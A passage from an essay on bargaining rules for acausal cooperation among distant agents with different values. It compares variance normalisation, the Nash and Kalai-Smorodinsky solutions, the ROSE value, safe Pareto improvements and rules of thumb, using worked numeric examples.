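In these examples it is obvious which two players would pair up, but with twenty sets of values, there are more than a million possible groups of two or more. Treutlein warns that if a compromise among everyone is unstable, cooperators face the difficult problem of finding the right coalition.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes what the resulting cooperation might look like. Four value systems might form a cluster around one shared priority and four others around a second, while a few members of both clusters work together on a third. Some agents would also help values outside their own cluster when they happen to be well placed to do so, and others would drop projects that hurt fellow participants. Karl would benefit from that restraint only if the others counted him as a participant.

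The essay argues that including more value systems isn't always better, because each added participant gets a smaller share of everyone's attention, and working out what unfamiliar values require takes time. It recommends mostly helping the values one knows well, partly because this makes it more likely that distant civilisations do the same with the values they know. This is sensible advice for agents with limited time, but it means someone like Karl could be excluded only because nobody nearby has heard of his values.

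An agent who wants to know what it would lose by declining to cooperate has to predict which groups would form without it. The own-values default requires no such prediction, so distant agents are more likely to agree on it, even where it doesn't match what would happen.

Agents can also disagree about whom to include and not notice it. Suppose that in Example 66 Ivan uses the own-values default and aims at (6, 6, 17), while Jane assumes that she and Ivan will cooperate without Karl and aims at (8, 8, 5). Ivan helps all three, and Jane helps only herself and Ivan. Ivan and Jane each get 7 and Karl gets 11, so Jane gains nothing over Ivan by excluding Karl. Karl gets 6 units more than his minimum only because Ivan happened to choose the own-values default.

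## Rules for choosing a cooperation point when defaults differ

If Ivan and Jane had followed the same rule, they would have aimed at the same outcome. Agents who can't communicate need a rule that each would find independently. The rule should not require them to agree on a default first, and it should leave all of them better off, since otherwise some have no reason to follow it. No proposed rule fully meets all three requirements.

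### Adding up rescaled utilities

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, which doesn't use a disagreement point. John Harsanyi proved that a compromise function must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities if it ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever every agent does. This is a good argument for using some weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights.

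Variance normalisation is one way to weight agents' utilities. It assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and rescales the utilities to have equal variance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defended this method in 2020. As Treutlein describes their argument, agents vote on a common utility function by submitting their own, and equal variance makes each agent equally likely to change which option wins, under strong assumptions about how little anyone knows.

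Having an equal say does not guarantee a gain. In Treutlein's example, two players have two actions each, and one player is left with −1. Treutlein treats all four outcomes as equally likely.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve themselves | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only the first serves herself | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Only the second serves himself | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
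| Neither does | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

The rule picks the third outcome. But no outcome in this game gives the first player more than 0, so no rule could give her a reason to take part. Variance normalisation therefore requires a sacrifice here even though no trade is possible.

The rule can also miss a trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose Laura can give up 2 units to produce 6 for Mark, and Mark can give up 2 to produce 1 for Laura. If all four outcomes are equally likely, variance normalisation counts one of Laura's units as worth 2.83 of Mark's. Both should then help, which gives Laura −1 and Mark 4. Yet both would gain if Mark always helped and Laura helped with probability 5/12, which is the Nash bargaining solution with the own-values default.

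Now suppose Mark could also destroy 4 units of Laura's utility without losing any of his own. Doing so would never maximize a weighted sum with positive weights. But the extra option makes Laura's utility vary more, so the rule scales it down, and one of her units now counts for only 1.32 of his. Laura should still help Mark, but he should no longer help her.

| Rule | Laura | Mark |
|---|---|---|
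| Both serve their own values | 0 | 0 |
| Variance normalisation | −1 | 4 |
| Variance normalisation, if Mark could also harm Laura | −2 | 6 |
| Nash solution from the own-values default | 0.17 | 0.5 |

So Mark benefits from being able to harm Laura even though the rule doesn't use a default and he never threatens her. Variance normalisation also requires the agents to agree on a list of options and a probability for each outcome, and distant agents could disagree about these as easily as about a default. Its main advantage is that agents who do agree on the weights miss no chance to make one of them better off without making another worse off.

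Laura might accept her loss if she followed the policy she would have chosen before learning her position. Suppose that agents with her values are in Mark's position with probability q and in hers otherwise, and that a unit is worth the same to them in either position. Before learning their position, they would expect 4q − (1 − q) from the version of the rule that gives Laura −1 and Mark 4, which is a gain if q is above one fifth.

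Treutlein answers that even updateless agents, or agents who know very little, have some beliefs about whether a trade will benefit them, and that the trade must be worthwhile given those beliefs. If q is only 0.1, agents with Laura's values expect to lose half a unit, so they should refuse the trade. His answer seems right, but it doesn't rule out variance normalisation for agents who expect to be in favourable positions often enough.

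The default still matters in either case, because Laura has to compare the rule's outcome with what would happen without it. If she had always helped Mark out of habit while he served himself, the default would be −2 for her and 6 for him. An outcome of −1 for Laura and 4 for Mark would then be a gain of 1 for her and a loss of 2 for him.

### The Nash solution from the own-values default

The Nash bargaining solution builds this comparison into the rule. Singling it out takes one further condition besides Pareto optimality and its other basic properties. This can be the condition about deleting unchosen options or Lensberg's multilateral stability, which Treutlein finds very appealing. Multilateral stability requires that if some agents keep their payoffs from the solution fixed and the others bargain again over what remains, the others arrive at the same payoffs as before.

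Models of actual negotiation also support the rule. In a standard model, players take turns making offers, and the talks have a small chance of breaking down after each refusal. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. The model supports using a factual default, but it doesn't support any particular one when there are no talks.

The condition that the agents' labels make no difference ignores how much each agent contributes, as Treutlein points out. It also leaves open what counts as one agent. In one of his examples, two of three players have the same utility function, and the three have one unit of surplus to divide between the pair's shared goal and the third player's goal. Nash's rule gives the shared goal two thirds of the surplus if the pair counts as two agents, but only half if it counts as one.

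Treutlein's population model weights each set of values by how common it is. In one case, three quarters of all agents have one set of values and a quarter have another, and the frontiers are circular, as they were for Grace and Henry. The own-values default gives the two sets 0.75 and 0.25. Nash's rule gives them about 0.92 and 0.39 with population weights, and about 0.88 and 0.48 with equal weights. Agents who agree on both the rule and the default could therefore still aim at different compromises if some weight sets of values by how common they are and others weight them equally.

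The main alternative to Nash's rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which picks the point on the Pareto frontier where every agent gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the disagreement point. If adding options improves one agent's best possible outcome but nobody else's, that agent can't end up with less, which Nash's rule doesn't guarantee.

Treutlein has three objections to this rule. He doubts that it is fairer, because splitting gains equally makes sense only if there is something like money that is worth the same to everyone. In his three-player example, the rule gives the shared goal only half of the surplus, though two of the three players have that goal. With more than two players, the rule also needs conditions that he finds contrived. He adds that searches for noncooperative models of Nash's rule turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for models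 of this one, though he concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and his rule came first. The number of papers on one planet is weak evidence about what reasoners elsewhere would find. A better reason to expect them to find Nash's rule is that maximising a product is simple.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has more than one version. Treutlein measures an agent's best outcome over everything feasible, while a common variant considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. The variant gives Alice 11.30 and Bob 3.85, almost the same as Nash's rule, but Treutlein's version gives them 10.96 and 4.02. Both versions start from a disagreement point, so switching to this rule would not help agents who disagree about defaults.

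Agents who have settled on the same payoffs may still not know which actions to take. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can trade one side's utility for the other's one for one, and the Nash solution gives each of them 1. Many pairs of actions produce these payoffs. If one agent produces 2 for herself and −1 for the other, expecting him to do the reverse, but he produces half a unit for each, she gets 2.5 and he gets −0.5. Treutlein thinks this is unlikely in practice because two frontiers would need flat stretches with exactly the same slope, and the even split would probably stand out anyway.

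The Nash solution changes continuously with the disagreement point, so agents with nearly the same default aim at nearly the same compromise. This helps when Alice and Bob disagree by a fraction of a unit, but not with Karl, whose default payoff could be 15 or 5 depending on what the others would do without him. The own-values default is probably the easiest for distant agents to find, but a compromise based on it may not be stable if some agents can cooperate without the rest.

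### A rule that resists threats

If agents disagree about whether threats should count, a rule that ignores harmful options would remove part of the dispute. Treutlein suggests that work on threat-resistant bargaining by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor may be relevant. That work produced a rule in 2022 called the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction.

It is easiest to explain when only Frank can act and Erin can only pay him. Frank would otherwise choose whatever is best for himself. Erin pays him just enough to make him willing to choose the action with the largest total payoff instead, and she keeps the rest of the gain. No other rule in this setting satisfies all of the following conditions:

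- Each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- The players waste nothing.
- Gaining options never hurts Frank.
- Giving the players costless ways to destroy each other's payoffs doesn't change the result.

When both can act, the rule averages the results of two orders, one with Erin moving first and one with Frank moving first. The first mover chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond with whatever maximises the total. Let V be the largest possible total, and let E and F be the most that Erin and Frank can each get by moving first. Erin then gets (V + E − F)/2 and Frank gets (V − E + F)/2.

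In the earlier game between Erin and Frank, V is 8. If Erin moves first and serves herself, Frank can get 3 by also serving himself, or he can help her, for a total of 7. She pays him enough to bring him up to 3 and keeps 4, the most she can get. Frank can also get 4 in this way, so the ROSE value is 4 each. If he harmed her instead, he would get at most 3, because the harm lowers the total as much as it lowers what Erin would get without a deal. With payments allowed, Nash's threat formula gave Erin 1.5 and Frank 6.5.

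Frank can still gain from being able to harm Erin if the harm depends on her choice. Suppose he gets a new option that has the same result as serving himself if Erin helps him, but leaves her with −3 if she doesn't. She would then help without compensation. Frank could get 5 by moving first, and the ROSE values would be 3.5 for Erin and 4.5 for him. Making the punishment a hundred times worse would gain him nothing more. Additive separability rules out such options, because under it the effect of Frank's action on Erin can't depend on what she does. The rule's main known weakness therefore matters less for distant agents than for people who deal with each other.

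The ROSE value doesn't require a disagreement point, but it still relies on a default, in which a player who receives no payment does what is best for that player. Under additive separability, the formula for two players simplifies so that Erin gets the most she can produce for herself, plus the difference between the most that Frank's action can produce in total and the most it can produce for him. The formula depends only on the players' options and values, so Carol's custom of giving away half of her resources would not affect it unless she valued the custom for its own sake. Two agents who disagree about whether her custom should count therefore have to resolve that dispute before they can both accept the rule.

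In such games, the ROSE value never leaves either player worse off than the own-values default, but it may not leave both better off. It gives Laura 0 and Mark 4. Mark gives Laura 2 to make up for what she loses by helping him and keeps the whole surplus, so Laura neither gains nor loses by taking part. Agents who have many opportunities to help others but whom nobody can help efficiently in return would have little reason to adopt this rule.

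Distant agents can't make payments, so they need a more complicated version. They pick a point on the Pareto frontier, treat the weights at that point as exchange rates for an imaginary currency, and calculate the ROSE values in that currency. The point qualifies if the calculation gives the same point. More than one point may qualify. The additively separable version of Erin and Frank's game has three, with payoffs of (4, 4), (3, 4.5) and (4.5, 3). The equal one stands out because the game is otherwise symmetric, but in a less symmetric game there may be no point that stands out in this way.

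Another version starts from a given disagreement point but uses it only to limit what each agent can claim. Grace can claim at most what she would get if Henry were held to his default payoff, and the same applies to Henry. The rule then picks a point where a line touching the frontier extends equally far in both directions before reaching these limits. If Grace and Henry each start from the mismatched default that favours them, each aims at 1.60 for themselves and 1.20 for the other, and each gets 1.40. They each got 1.38 with Nash's rule and 1.41 with a shared default, so in this case the rule reduces the loss from disagreeing about defaults but does not eliminate it.

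The ROSE value is probably the hardest of these rules for agents to find independently. Its uniqueness proof covers only the case where one player acts, and the version for more than two players averages over every order in which they could move. With twenty sets of values, there are more than two quintillion orders, though a random sample of them would approximate the average well. Distant agents seem more likely to converge on the simpler principle behind the rule, that nobody should profit from an option they would use only to hurt someone.

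### Beating every disputed default

Agents who can't agree on a default could accept only compromises that everyone would prefer to every default in dispute. A compromise passes this test if it gives each agent more than the highest payoff that agent would get under any of those defaults.

For Erin and Frank, a payoff of 4 each passes because both do better than under the own-values default (3 each) and the threat default (−3 and 2). The compromise calculated from threats fails because it gives Erin only 2.5, less than the 3 she gets under the own-values default. For Grace and Henry, the equal split passes under all four combinations of serving oneself and doing nothing.

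The test's result for Alice and Bob depends on how far apart their defaults are. Suppose they dispute whether Alice would have spent a quarter of a unit on Bob anyway. The highest default payoffs are then 10 for Alice and 3.87 for Bob. The original Nash solution fails because it gives Bob 3.84, but spending 2 units on him in each place passes, with 11 for Alice and 4 for Bob. If the disputed amount is a whole unit, Bob's highest default payoff is 4.58. No compromise can give him that much without taking Alice below 10, so none passes. A compromise can pass only if the disputed amount is less than about 0.86 of a unit.

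The test also fails for the disputed dollar, where Alice needs more than $3 and Bob will send less than $2.50. And it fails for Karl, who can't get more than 15 if Ivan and Jane both get more than 8.

When several compromises pass, the agents still have to choose one. They could apply Nash's rule with the highest default payoffs as the disagreement point. In the dispute over a quarter of a unit, Alice and Bob would each spend about 2.18 units on Bob, so that Alice gets 10.64 and Bob gets 4.18. This spending lies between the 1.85 and 2.24 units each would spend on Bob in the two compromises they would have aimed for separately, and it wastes nothing because both agents use the same disagreement point.

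But the agents now have to agree on which defaults to include. Adding a default never makes the test less strict, and one extravagant default can rule out every compromise. For example, Frank could propose a default in which Erin helps him while he serves himself. That would give him 5, the most he can get in their game. Distant agents can't propose defaults to each other, so each has to guess which ones the others consider reasonable. The test works best when there are only a few plausible defaults and cooperation produces much more than any of them.

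### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes what looks like a formal version of this test. Players leave a game to representatives, and by default each player tells her representative to play as well as possible. The players could instead agree to have the representatives consider only some of the strategies and value the outcomes differently. This agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the default, however the representatives would have played.

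For example, suppose two representatives can each demand a disputed prize, and if both do, they fight and each player loses 3 units. The players could replace the fight with a token one in which each loses only 1, and tell the representatives to treat the loss as 3. Nothing has changed for the representatives, so they should behave as before. If they would have fought, each player is 2 units better off, and otherwise nobody is worse off. The argument assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proofs of safe improvements typically need assumptions of this kind.

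Safe improvements are less demanding than the every-default test in one way. Suppose the representatives might end up with 10 for Alice and 0 for Bob, or the reverse, and some change would add 1 to each player's payoff in both cases. That change is safe because each player does better in each case than they would have without it. A single compromise would have to give both players more than 10 to beat both outcomes.

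But this works only if the players agree about what the default is, even if they can't predict its result. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) addresses a similar uncertainty, where someone has to choose a game for others without knowing which equilibrium they would reach. If Erin thinks that Frank would serve himself without a deal, however, and he measures from a threat, they don't agree on what a safe change would have to improve on. A compromise that gave Erin 2.5 and Frank 4.75 would be better for both than his default, but not better for both than hers.

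Safe improvements also require a way to make commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that the players can check afterwards by observing the game, including promises not to take certain actions. If Frank could make such a promise not to use his harmful option, the threat default would disappear. But Erin never observes what he does, so she couldn't check his promise. At most, she could treat her own willingness to give up such options as evidence that he has given up his. That would use evidential cooperation to settle its own terms, and it would work only if their attitudes to threats were strongly correlated.

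### Rules of thumb

Agents can also use heuristics instead of calculating an exact compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on heuristics began as a note for internal discussion, and its introduction describes it as "half-baked and unpolished". Its heuristics include considering everything that cooperators value and working on whatever one is relatively best placed to do, even if it isn't the top priority by one's own values. Another is to look for projects that are good by many value systems, though not the top priority under any of them. A third is to avoid large harms to others' values.

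None of these specifies how much an agent should do, but a rough rule can still capture most of the gains. Suppose Grace and Henry each help the other as long as a little more effort does at least twice as much good for the other as it would for themselves. Each then produces about 0.89 units for their own values and 0.45 for the other's, so both get 1.34. They keep 82 per cent of the gain from the exact compromise, and neither has to know the other's default. However, they have to compare a unit of Grace's utility with a unit of Henry's, which Nash's rule avoids.

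Such rules don't guarantee that everyone gains. Under the same two-to-one rule, Laura should help Mark, because he gains three times what she gives up, but Mark should not help Laura, because she would gain only half what he gave up. She ends up with −2, as she did under variance normalisation when Mark could harm her. An agent might accept this risk if she expects to receive help in other relationships, but she can't confirm this for any particular partner.

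These rules are simple, which makes them easier for agents to find independently, but "help when the other agent gains much more than you lose" could mean a ratio of two to one or ten to one. This ambiguity matters less when the stakes are very unequal. If Dan spends 1 unit on maintaining the dam, he saves Bob 4, so under the two-to-one rule Dan should maintain it whether his default is to maintain it or neglect it.
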